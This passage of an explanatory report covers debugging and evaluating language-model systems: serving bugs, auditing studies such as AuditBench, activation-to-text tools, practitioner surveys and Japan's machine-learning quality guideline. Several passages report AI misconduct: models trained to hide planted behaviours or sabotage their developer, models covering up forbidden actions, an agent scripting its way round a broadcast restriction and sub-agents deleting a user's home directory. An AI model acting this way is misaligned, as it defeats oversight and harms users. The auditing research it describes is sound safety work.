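The earliest bug began on 5 August, when software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages from a user whose request had been misrouted were likely to go to the same server, so some people were badly affected while others noticed nothing.

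On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug was the hardest to find. To pick the next token, the software first has to find the most probable ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The cause was a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. A workaround for a different problem had been hiding the bug since December 2024. In August, engineers believed they had fixed the cause of that other problem, so they removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug.

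Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. The test scores also varied a lot from run to run. Users' complaints were better evidence, but they described different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

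These were conventional bugs with conventional fixes. Once engineers had found them, they corrected the routing, reversed the misconfiguration and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. But the model's opacity made the bugs harder to find. If an online shop charges £4 for delivery that should be free, a programmer knows at once that something is broken, whereas a slightly worse answer from a language model could come from the model itself, the servers or the randomness in how it chooses words.

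Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and it said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which should catch the stray Thai text.

### Searching for behaviour that researchers planted

After a real incident, investigators can't look up the true cause to check their conclusion. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the behaviour themselves, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image classifiers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did the same with language models. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattery, self-promotion, secret political loyalty and subtle arguments against regulating AI.

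They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or artificially written documents, then trained the models not to admit to it. Before this second step, the models trained on documents admitted to the behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations did so for about 9%. The more effective of two methods for the second step lowered these figures to about 2% and 1%.

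An AI agent then investigated each model by chatting with it, keeping a log and listing the behaviours it suspected. The agent could make up to ten final guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

When it could only chat with the model, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. It easily found behaviours that appeared in nearly every response, such as flattery, but often missed those that needed a particular trigger. The best tools raised its average success rate above 50% without access to the model's internals. With these tools, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

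One of the planted behaviours was to praise the work of Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. An investigator who didn't mention working for Anthropic would see nothing odd. But one tool had the model write messages as if it were the user. The model had been trained on conversations with Anthropic's staff, so some of these messages introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher. When the investigating agent sent them back, the model responded with lavish praise, and the agent worked out the rule.

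Tools that read a model's activations gave mixed results. The best was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, it raised the success rate from 0% to 88%, but its answers were often too general to help. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often label, sometimes revealed the topic directly. For one model, the most active features included "AI governance and oversight".

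Several tools did better on their own than when the agent used them. They produced evidence that would have identified the behaviour, but the agent used them only a few times, followed a false lead or mistook the evidence for a harmless quirk. The data scientists who saw a spike at age 38 and thought it made sense had a similar difficulty.

AuditBench is more informative about evaluation than about debugging, because the agent had to discover what a model did. Anyone could see that ChatGPT talked about goblins, and the problem was to find out why. The researchers also chose all 14 behaviours, and accidental ones may be easier or harder to find.

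At Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a similar search with a person involved, to test the methods the company uses to check its models before release. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, so this was an easier test than most of AuditBench.

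A test closer to debugging uses a model that Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a hidden goal. Researchers first asked human teams to uncover the goal, then gave an AI agent the same task. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent also succeeded, using chat, data analysis and tools for examining the model's internals. At one point the agent guessed from the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

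### Translating activations into words

A newer tool turns activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy receives a list of activations, h, and writes a short text about it. The other receives only the text and tries to rebuild the list. Training reduces the error

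‖h − h′‖²

where h′ is the rebuilt list. SMIRK's safety cage also compressed its input and rebuilt it, but there the compressed version was a set of numbers that meant nothing to people. Here it is text that an engineer can read. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means rebuilding them perfectly, the tool scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The texts kept referring to Russian well before the model began its answer. In one prompt, these references began before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers found the same early signs in conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

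The model seemed to infer the user's native language from small cues. The researchers guessed that some of the fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response that someone had forgotten to translate. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The stray Thai in August 2025 had looked much the same to users as the Russian, but it came from a misconfigured server. An engineer who read only the answers could not have told the two faults apart. In the Russian case, the tool suggested where to look and the training data confirmed it.

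Engineers can't assume that what the tool writes is true, because its training doesn't directly reward true claims. For instance, when given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Its claims about broad themes are more reliable than its claims about details, and a claim that recurs across several tokens is more likely to be true than one that appears once.

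Even a reliable theme in these texts can mislead. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The texts referred to deception, but only at the moment the model gave its answer, so the researchers took the references as a sign that it had registered the mismatch, rather than that it planned to mislead the user. A separate method of tracing the computation supported a more mundane explanation, that the model had already worked out 491 and relied on that more than on the tool.

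Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents investigating the model that had the hidden goal. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data. This could help a team whose training records are incomplete, although running the tool still requires access to the model's activations.

### What Anthropic now uses these tools for

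Other companies have also become interested in practical uses for this research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a change of direction by Google DeepMind's team much like Anthropic's. OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

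One reason for the change at Anthropic is that engineers may soon learn less from what models write. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read it for signs of trouble. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

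Another reason is that the number of incidents to explain is growing. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what in the situation led a model to act as it did. The model's outputs may not contain the answer, so Anthropic's team has put a lot of work into these investigations.

Lindsey says a complete account of how a model works has been hard to achieve, but translating activations into text is going well enough that Anthropic uses monitors based on it for deployed models. The team does not yet trust these tools to be its main safeguard.

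## Teams building products on language models: from test results to repairs

Most companies that build a product on a language model rent the model from a provider, so they can't search its training records the way OpenAI did for the goblins. They send the model text over the internet and get text back. When an answer is wrong, they can't repair the model itself, but they can rewrite the prompt, supply different documents, adjust a few settings, change the surrounding software or switch to another model.

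For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on products built on language models. The products included a system that writes up clinical conversations, voice assistants for cars and a tool for analysing legal documents. The interviewees' organisations ranged from fewer than five people to more than 500. Seventeen of the 19 collected test results but could not turn them into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap.

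### Ten ways to evaluate a product

The interviewees' evaluation work fell into ten practices. The last three are organisational, but they affect what a team measures and whether anyone acts on the results.

| Practice | Example | Interviewees (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | Try some prompts and see if the answers feel right | 12 |
| User feedback | Thumbs up or down; watching people use the product | 17 |
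| Expert review | Lawyers check legal answers | 15 |
| Automated tests | A second model judges the answers | 13 |
| Defining the qualities to judge | Turn "useful" into "saves money or improves quality" | 14 |
| Choosing measures | Report one number that managers can follow | 14 |
| Building reusable tests | Tie each test to a requirement | 11 |
| Agreeing on aims | Hold a workshop on what "quality" means | 13 |
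| Keeping records | Save prompts and definitions of measures | 6 |
| Winning support | Persuade managers to pay for evaluation | 10 |

A vibe check can be quite orderly. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters, considered how each line would sound aloud, and used her personal judgement to give it a mark in a huge spreadsheet.

User feedback is easy to collect but often gives little information about the fault. A thumbs-down on a legal answer doesn't show which of many possible mistakes the user noticed. Watching people use the product gives more detail and sometimes changes what counts as a mistake. In tests of a car's voice assistant, technical staff saw bugs in results that delighted users.

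Six interviewees looked at public benchmarks or rankings when choosing a model, but nobody ran a full benchmark suite on a finished product. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

Teams may have to compromise on what to measure. One interviewee discovered in a meeting that the designers, product managers and engineers were talking about different things. They settled on groundedness (whether the customer's own documents support an answer), which she said was the option her colleagues rejected least.

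### A groundedness score of 0.5

The same interviewee then asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5. The developers didn't want to answer and promised only to "monitor for trends". When she asked if they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers questions from the leaflets that come with medicines. A retrieval system picks a few passages, the prompt tells the model to answer from them, and a judge model checks whether the passages support the answer. On 100 test questions, 50 answers pass. In one failure, a customer asks about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. The chatbot says it is fine, although the leaflet says to ask a pharmacist first.

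| Suspect | What may have gone wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The leaflet is missing or out of date | Look it up by hand |
| Retrieval | The system picked the wrong passage, or cut it off before the warning | Paste in the right passage and ask again |
| Prompt | It asks for a reassuring tone and never says to stick to the passages | Change that instruction and nothing else |
| Settings | The model chooses its words too randomly | Ask the same question 20 times |
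| Model | It ignores the passage despite a clear prompt | Give another model the same prompt and passage |
| Judge | It misread the passage or the answer | Have a pharmacist review a sample |

If the team pastes the right passages into the prompts for all 50 failed questions and 30 answers now pass, retrieval looks like the main cause of the failures. Some of those 30 may have passed by luck, though. If five answers pass when the team reruns the 50 questions unchanged, the passages probably explain about 25 of the 30. The remaining failures need further checks.

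A fault can also come from several components together, or "the combination of these six things", as one interviewee put it. A team then needs a separate set of tests to find it. With three options for each of six components, there are 3⁶ = 729 versions of the system, and running 100 questions on each would produce 72,900 answers to judge.

Some feedback is even harder to trace to a specific cause. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising. The team accepted her criticism, but the cause could have been the tone, the persona in the prompt, the length of the answers or the order of the conversation.

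Repairs often require changes outside the program code. In *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) read 100 closed issue reports from four open-source projects. Of the 64 that concerned AI components, 28 required changes outside the code: ten to build or runtime settings, seven to software libraries, five to prompts, three to data and three to training settings. Developers of AutoGPT, an agent program, resolved one issue by redesigning the prompts and changing the context they gave the model. Two of the four projects are toolkits for building models, so a chatbot company would probably see a different mix.

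Teams that can't find the cause sometimes start from scratch. Others release the product anyway, especially when the results arrive late. One interviewee said this leaves a team with "known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in".

### Three strategies for closing the gap

Van der Maden and colleagues propose three strategies, which they say come from successful teams in their study and from related research.

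**Teams can plan the evaluation along with the product.** For each component, they write down the most likely failure, how they would notice it, and what they could adjust. One interviewee used system-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering. He listed the outcomes he wanted to avoid, identified the hazards that could cause them, turned these into requirements, and tied every test to a requirement. The pharmacy might require the retrieval system to find the warning passage for any question about combining medicines. If that test fails, the team knows where to look, much as SMIRK's developers could trace a false detection back to the hazard of ghost braking.

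**Teams keep interpreting test results during development.** They keep a shared log in which they turn impressions into guesses they can test, and meet for half an hour a week to update their criteria. When experts mark an answer wrong, teams also ask them to explain why. For example, a pharmacist's comment that "this advice comes from the children's leaflet" suggests that the system retrieved the wrong document.

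**The team changes one thing at a time**, such as the prompt. It then measures the effect and records the date, the result and whether it kept the change. This is ordinary experimental practice, but it can miss faults that appear only when two components interact. Small gains may also be luck. Suppose a new prompt fixes 15 answers and spoils 10, raising the score from 50 to 55. If each of those 25 changes was equally likely to be a fix or a failure, there would be at least 15 fixes about one time in five.

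Van der Maden and colleagues did not check whether teams that follow these strategies repair more faults. Some of their examples of success also come from people who described the gap. For example, the interviewee who recommended building the evaluation tools before the product also asked how to use the results to make decisions. The strategies are sensible and easy to try, but we can't tell from the interviews how much they help.

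### What Microsoft's teams had tried

Large companies have more staff and better tools but face many of the same difficulties. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people at Microsoft and then emailed a survey to 12,878. Of the 332 who responded, 182 answered the part about language models. The study lists 19 "emerging solutions" for quality assurance, and the table gives the survey figures for nine of them.

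| Solution | Had tried it | Tried it and found it no use |
|---|---|---|
| Tests beyond single components, such as reliability tests | 61% | 0.7% |
| New measures of live use, such as how often the model apologises | 58% | 0.7% |
| Custom quality measures, developed with experts | 57% | 2% |
| Subjective and objective measures together | 54% | 0.7% |
| A language model as judge of subjective qualities | 51% | 3.3% |
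| Extensive safeguards around the model | 44% | 2.9% |
| Tests that accept a range of answers | 43% | 0.7% |
| Automated tests of the whole system | 38% | 0.6% |
| Automated tests on a schedule | 30% | 0.7% |

Hardly anyone called a solution useless, but the survey counted people as satisfied even if they found it only "somewhat useful". About 77% of respondents reported manual effort in evaluation. Van der Maden and colleagues wrongly cite this figure as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing.

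Judge models were popular, but about 66% of respondents agreed that evaluations using language models were unreliable and often had to be repeated. Several teams therefore used the model for a first pass and had people review its verdicts. Others used a judge model unnecessarily, for instance to check the syntax of generated code, which an ordinary program can do with certainty.

Engineers also had to get used to tests that are not expected to pass completely. One interviewee described a benchmark with 63 failures as acceptable because it showed the system's limits. Colleagues with a background in conventional software wanted all 63 fixed.

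Privacy rules make debugging harder by barring engineers from reading customers' conversations. One team has a language model review anonymised conversations and report only how well they went. Another team's product showed users the judge's rating of an answer and asked if they agreed. The team saw the judge's and users' ratings but not the text, and took a large difference between them as a sign that the prompt was working badly, though it could equally have meant that the judge was wrong.

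Most of the 19 solutions help a team detect failures or limit the damage, and none is mainly a way to find the cause. The closest is involving data scientists in writing tests, which a third of respondents had tried. An engineer whose team had no data scientist said they didn't know what was going on or how to fix it.

### Agents that stop for a person

Faults are harder to find in an agent because they could be in any step, and each step depends on the ones before. If every step has a 98% chance of being right, all the steps will be right in about 82% of ten-step runs and about 36% of 50-step runs.

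*Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in use or on trial. Of the 60 in this group who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it takes fewer than five. Interviewees gave several reasons for limiting the steps, including the difficulty of the tasks and the unpredictability of the agents' plans. A short run also leaves fewer steps to inspect when something goes wrong.

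People do much of the checking too. Of the 31 respondents who answered a question about evaluation, 74% had people verify the agent's outputs, 52% used a model as judge and 42% used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues describe the 74% as relying primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show which one they relied on most. With so few answers, the true share using human evaluation could plausibly be from 57% to 86%.

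Fifteen of the 20 case-study teams had no benchmark, meaning a collection of tasks with expected answers. One reason is that teams may not learn the right answer for a long time. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learns of some mistakes only when a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money. Some teams have a judge model give each answer a confidence score. They send the low-scoring answers to experts, along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones, because a wrong answer can still score high.

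The survey ran from July to October 2025, and agents have changed quickly since then. Pan and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as evidence of how teams think about deployment rather than as percentages that will stay accurate.

### Evaluation comes first

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) is a more recent study of people who build coding agents, which write and repair software. Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 of these practitioners at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more.

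Lyu and colleagues found teams moving towards evaluation-driven development, in which a team decides early how it will judge the agent and uses the results to guide each round of changes. "Without evaluation, you are completely blind," one interviewee said. At one organisation, teams build their own benchmark for almost every feature. They add that not every team has adopted the full process.

Of the 20 interviewees, 18 lacked a trustworthy sign that a coding agent's work was good, even though coding should be an easy case for this approach because a computer can run the agent's program and test it. Teams often judge an agent by tests that programmers wrote earlier for human code, because those tests already exist, whether or not they still describe what anyone wants. Suppose the online shop's old test looks for the words "Free delivery" on the page. An agent that rewrites the page to show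 "Delivery: £0" would fail, though customers pay the right amount. Another agent could pass every test with code that is slow, insecure or hard to maintain.

Interviewees struggled most to define what they called taste, a very experienced developer's knowledge of where to make a change and what a good solution looks like. They had no way to measure it.

The other complaints were about keeping an evaluation usable. Scores vary between identical runs, as they do for chatbots, so a team may not know whether a failure came from chance or from its own design. One interviewee said public benchmarks lose their value within about three months because developers optimise for them. Building a realistic test environment takes a lot of work, and running it after every change can cost too much.

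### When the provider changes the model

A product built on a provider's model can also start behaving differently when the team has changed nothing, because the provider has updated the model. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything". After an update, the agent may plan its work or use its tools differently.

A better model can also cause problems. Suppose the pharmacy's old model often left out warnings, so the team added an instruction to repeat every warning. The new model might follow that instruction so closely that customers stop reading. One interviewee said mechanisms built to support a weaker model had become "shackles" on a stronger one.

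About 40% of the Microsoft respondents reported problems with moving to a new model. One engineer there described a routine of rerunning the tests, trying to provoke harmful answers, getting approval from a safety board, and comparing the versions in an A/B test. In the study by Pan and colleagues, some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one because an upgrade could break the agent's workflow. This works only while the provider still offers the old model.

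To notice an unannounced change, a team has to repeat the same tests regularly and know how much the scores normally vary. Few tools help with this. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 software packages for evaluating models. Thirteen of them calculate the uncertainty of a score, and five raise an alert when a score falls between runs.

### Twelve practices and their ratings

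Lyu and colleagues collected 12 practices that their interviewees used or proposed. The survey respondents rated each on a scale from "very ineffective" to "essential".

| Practice | Rated effective |
|---|---|
| Write recurring project knowledge down as reusable instructions for the agent | 83.8% |
| Have the agent stop and ask a person when it lacks knowledge | 83.5% |
| Enforce critical limits in software, not in the prompt | 80.8% |
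| Combine several kinds of evaluation and keep updating them | 78.2% |
| Reduce evaluation costs with smaller samples and cheaper models | 75.3% |
| Decide how to check a task before assigning it | 75% |
| Give the agent information only as it needs it | 73.1% |
| Use results from live use, such as defects prevented | 70.5% |
| Separate lasting support software from fixes for a model's current weaknesses | 67.9% |
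| Keep the specifications and tests needed to regenerate the code | 67.1% |
| Treat the amount of code as a warning sign, not a target | 65.8% |
| Let AI maintain the code that people no longer understand | 53.9% |

These ratings are opinions about short descriptions of practices that respondents had not necessarily tried. Fifty-five of the 80 respondents came through Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. The researchers did exclude anyone who couldn't show they had built such an agent.

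Two incidents explain the support for limits enforced in software. In one, an agent that was not allowed to broadcast messages spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way round the restriction. In the other, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. An agent without permission to delete the directory can't delete it, even if it loses track of its instructions.

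In the lowest-rated practice, which is also the closest to debugging, developers who can't understand the generated code ask an AI to find and fix the cause of a bug, then rerun the old tests. This relies on tests that many interviewees did not trust, and it may remove the symptom without anyone learning what was wrong.

### Following an agent's mistakes

Tools for debugging agents start from a log of each run, which records the agents' messages, the tools they used and the results. Commercial products such as AgentOps and Langfuse display these logs with the time and cost of each step. These products are designed for developers, but even developers can find a long log hard to read.

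*XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at a multinational organisation about their difficulties. One sometimes waited ten minutes for a whole run to finish just to check a fix. Another passed each agent's output through ordinary code before it reached the next agent, and often couldn't tell whether the agent or the code was at fault. A third had seen agents carry on to the end after something had clearly gone wrong.

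The researchers then built XAGEN, a tool for workflows in which several agents share a job. It works in four steps:

1. It reads the log as the agents run and picks out each agent, task and tool.
2. It draws them as a flowchart, and each box lights up when its turn comes.
3. After each task, a judge model compares the output with the task description, the expected result and any comments from experts. It answers yes, no or unsure, which count as 1, 0 and 0.5, and gives a reason. A ring around the box shows the average over past runs.
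4. The user edits an agent's instructions in the same window and runs the workflow again.

Suppose one agent finds research papers, a second summarises them and a third puts the summaries into a table. The table turns out almost empty. If the judge approved the list of papers but rejected the summaries, the user can check the second agent first instead of reading the whole log.

However, the judge doesn't see what each agent received from the one before it. If the first agent passes on only titles, the judge may reject both the summaries and the table, although neither later agent caused the fault. Starting with the earliest rejected task is a reasonable rule, provided the judge hasn't wrongly approved an earlier one. To confirm the cause, the user would have to give the second agent a good list of papers by hand and see if the table improves. An interviewee had asked for something like this,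 a breakpoint that stops a run so the user can inspect everything up to that point, but it is not among XAGEN's three main features.

Eight people tried XAGEN on two workflows that the researchers had deliberately set up badly, one for designing a web page and one for writing a literature review. They also used raw logs and AgentOps for comparison, and rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best, and some copied the judge's reasons straight into their new prompts.

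Wang and colleagues measured only these ratings, not how long people took to find an error or whether their corrections worked, though they say they plan to. The participants came from the researchers' own organisation and had 20 minutes per session, too little time for many rounds of repair. Data scientists in an earlier study were confident in their explanation tools while missing visible faults, so good ratings are weak evidence that a tool finds the causes of errors.

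### Will vibe checks disappear?

Practitioners are divided about informal checking. In interviews by van der Maden and colleagues, one practitioner called vibe checks "irreplaceable", and another said his team's methods were "not at all scientific". The researchers argue that manual checks are a necessary response to the nature of language models, whereas earlier research, in their reading, treats them as a burden or a temporary stage until better measures arrive.

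They give four reasons. Providers build models for general use, so public benchmarks don't cover a particular product. Many answers can be acceptable, and users may reasonably disagree about which ones are. Familiar measures don't help teams decide what to do next. And new evaluation software often takes more effort to learn than teams think it is worth.

Better software could remove the last reason, so that reason doesn't show that the need is permanent. Several studies have found teams checking by hand, but this doesn't show it either, because those teams may lack the time or money for anything else. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that their backgrounds influence which problems they see as fundamental.

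A better argument is that somebody has to notice a quality before anyone can measure it. An interviewee who works on an educational platform turns what he likes and dislikes in its stories into criteria. A language model then looks for examples of each strength or weakness, and he makes the final decision. At OpenAI, a researcher had to notice a few goblins before anyone counted them. Pan and colleagues also suggest that human checks may remain a deliberate part of an agent's design.

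But informal checks miss many problems. The team with the patronising chatbot saw nothing wrong with it until someone unlike them tried it. Informal checks also miss rare failures, because one person can try only a limited number of conversations.

The two sides are closer than they sound, since van der Maden and colleagues also want teams to work towards systematic evaluation. They object to the idea that measurements will make the informal checks unnecessary. The designer with the spreadsheet already combines both methods. Her marks are subjective, but if the provider updates the model, she can rerun the same prompts and compare the new marks with the old ones.

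## Japan's quality guideline: stating a level and the practices for reaching it

Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) published comments from the owner of an industrial plant in Japan and from a company that sells AI systems for looking after plant equipment. The owner would let AI look after only unimportant equipment, because nobody had assessed the AI's reliability well enough, but added that such equipment may not need inspecting at all. The company had trouble getting plant owners to understand how reliable its product was.

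Buyers and sellers of machine-learning systems lacked an agreed way to state how good a system must be and what its developers must do to reach that level. AIST, a Japanese public research institute, proposed one in June 2020. The third edition of its *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023) is the latest in English. The guideline is voluntary and covers models trained on labelled examples. Customers can write the guideline's requirements into contracts, and suppliers can use them to estimate how much work a job will take.

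### Three kinds of quality

Suppose a ready-meal factory photographs each meal on the conveyor belt and uses a model to check the photographs for bits of plastic. AIST gives failing to detect objects in food as an example of a safety failure.

AIST separates three kinds of quality. Quality in use is the quality of the whole product, such as whether customers get meals without plastic in them. External quality is what the model has to contribute, such as spotting plastic under any lighting in the factory. Internal quality is what developers can measure or manage while they build the model, such as whether the training photographs include clear plastic on white rice.

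The five external qualities are safety, performance, fairness, privacy and security. AIST doesn't believe that a number can generally capture them well enough. Its method depends on the internal qualities, which developers are supposed to improve to achieve external quality and assess to show that they have achieved it.

Safety has seven levels: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The top four correspond to the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic control systems. AIST added the fractions because many uses of machine learning, especially in online services, can do only minor damage, and IEC 61508 puts all of these in a single class that needs no SIL.

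Performance has three levels. Level 2 applies if the product must reach a certain score to be usable, or if a contract requires one. Level 1 means best effort and applies, for instance, when a team can release a model early and improve it later. At level 0, the team doesn't yet know what to measure.

Fairness also has three levels. The highest applies if the law demands equal treatment, or if a system uses personal data and directly affects people's rights. AIST doesn't treat every gap between groups as unfairness. For example, a protective device must be safe for people of any sex or build, and AIST counts this as a safety requirement. A developer could meet a fairness requirement by making the device less safe for the people it protects best.

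Privacy has three levels too. Security has none, so teams assess the risk of attacks case by case.

### From the harm to a level

To find the safety level, a team considers how bad the harm could be and whether a person could prevent it.

| Possible harm | Nobody can prevent it | Someone monitoring the system can prevent it | A person always checks or operates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | * | * | * |
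| Permanent disability | * | 2 | 1 |
| Serious injury | * | 1 | 0.2 |
| Minor injury | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Damage that threatens the company's survival | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Serious damage to the business | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Considerable damage | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Slight loss of profit | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

An asterisk means the team must first apply IEC 61508, or the equivalent standard for its industry, and use the resulting SIL as the level.

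A customer who bites on a piece of plastic might cut their gum, which is a minor injury. If the machine alone decides which meals to ship, the table gives level 1. If a worker watches the belt and can pull out a meal, it gives level 0.2. But the factory might also have to recall a whole batch, which it classes as considerable damage. For that damage, the table gives level 2 without a worker and level 1 with one. The highest level applies, so the factory with a worker needs level 1.

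The factory can lower the requirement for the model by adding a safeguard. For example, an ordinary program could override the model and reject any meal whose X-ray density is outside set limits. If engineers have established the program's quality by conventional methods, the model needs to meet only the next level down, 0.2. The safety cage in SMIRK, the Swedish braking system, would probably not have qualified for this reduction, because its main part was a neural network.

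The table is quick to use, but it leaves a lot to judgement. It gives no monetary amounts, so a company can drop a level by calling a recall "considerable" instead of "serious". It also gives full credit for human monitoring without setting a standard for how well the person must do it. A worker who watches thousands of meals an hour will miss some. The table doesn't include how often the harm could occur, though the fourth edition lets teams consider frequency where their industry's safety standard does.

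### What the factory has to do

AIST divides the practices for each internal quality into grades, usually from 1 to 3. Safety level 0.1 requires at least grade 1, level 0.2 at least grade 2, and level 1 grade 3. The factory's contract also requires the system to find 99% of plastic fragments, which is performance level 2. That alone would require only grade 2, so the safety level determines the grade. The table summarises what the factory has to do, assuming it hasn't added the X-ray program.

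| Internal quality | Practice required |
|---|---|
| Analysis of the problem | Work out how plastic could reach a customer, using a method such as fault tree analysis; study earlier projects; record the reasons for each choice |
| Data design | Decide which combinations of conditions the data must cover |
| Coverage of the data | Collect enough photographs of each combination and look for hidden patterns in them |
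| Balance of the data | Estimate in advance how many photographs each rare risk needs |
| Soundness of the data | Write labelling rules, double-check the labels and assess the risk of tampering |
| Correctness of the model | Fix the measure and the pass mark before validation; test the whole system on risky cases |
| Stability of the model | Provide some formal guarantee for inputs outside the datasets |
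| Reliability of the software | Check that the ordinary software meets SIL 1; test the model in its real environment |
| Upkeep in operation | Monitor the system and test every update before installing it |

When designing the data, the team might identify six conditions that could affect detection: the dish, the lighting, the speed of the belt, and the colour, size and position of the fragment. If each has four possible values, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, too many to photograph thoroughly.

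The team can instead require every pair of values to appear, such as clear plastic in dim light. Six conditions form 15 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 240 cases. A single photograph covers 15 of them. The data could still include clear plastic in dim light and clear plastic on rice but never clear plastic on rice in dim light. Covering every combination of three values would prevent this but requires 1,280 cases. AIST lets the team choose according to how serious the risk is.

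The team must also separate impossible cases from rare ones. AIST's example is snow in Tokyo, which a team building a self-driving car can ignore in summer but not in spring. If the team doesn't record this decision, nobody can tell later whether a missing photograph is an oversight.

Next, the team checks the photographs within each case. If it took all its pictures of blue plastic on an afternoon when the lens was smeared, the model could learn to look for the smear. At grade 3, the team has to look for such correlations, for example by extracting features from the images and comparing them. This can catch a shortcut before training, but only if the chosen features capture the smear.

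A dataset that keeps natural proportions may contain too few examples of a rare risk. If an event happens once in a million cases and the model needs 100 examples, the dataset would need 100 million cases. The factory will therefore include far more plastic in its data than its meals really contain. The model may then reject more good meals, but the added safety justifies this. For a shop that forecasts sales, AIST suggests that keeping the natural proportions may be right, since extra training on one or two snowy days a year could make the forecasts for all other days less accurate.

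AIST tells the factory to set its pass mark before testing but doesn't say what the mark should be. The mark also means little without enough test photographs. Even if the model finds the plastic in all 100 test photographs of one pair, it could still be missing up to about 3% of such fragments.

The stability requirement is the hardest to meet. Grade 2 requires tests on slightly altered pictures, which any team can do. Grade 3 requires a formal guarantee, and AIST describes the methods for this as research that "might be used in system development in the future". Verifiers have since proved properties of large image classifiers, but each proof covers only small changes to one photograph. The factory could arguably satisfy the requirement with a few hundred such proofs without learning anything about how its model handles a fragment of a new shape.

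Once the system is running, the factory has to monitor it. Customers find the fragments the system misses, so the factory might check it each morning by putting test meals with known pieces of plastic on the belt. Before every update, the team tests the new model on the original test set, a regularly refreshed one and data from the belt. AIST warns that users may not accept negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, even if the new model is better on average. It also warns that the argument for a system's quality can fail if privacy or contract rules stop the team from using its planned test data.

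The guideline is most specific about products that can do limited harm. For safety levels 2 to 4, AIST says in most places that it will work out the extra requirements later. It doesn't expect anyone to assign level 3 or 4 to a machine-learning component, and advises redesigning the system instead.

### Editions for newer models

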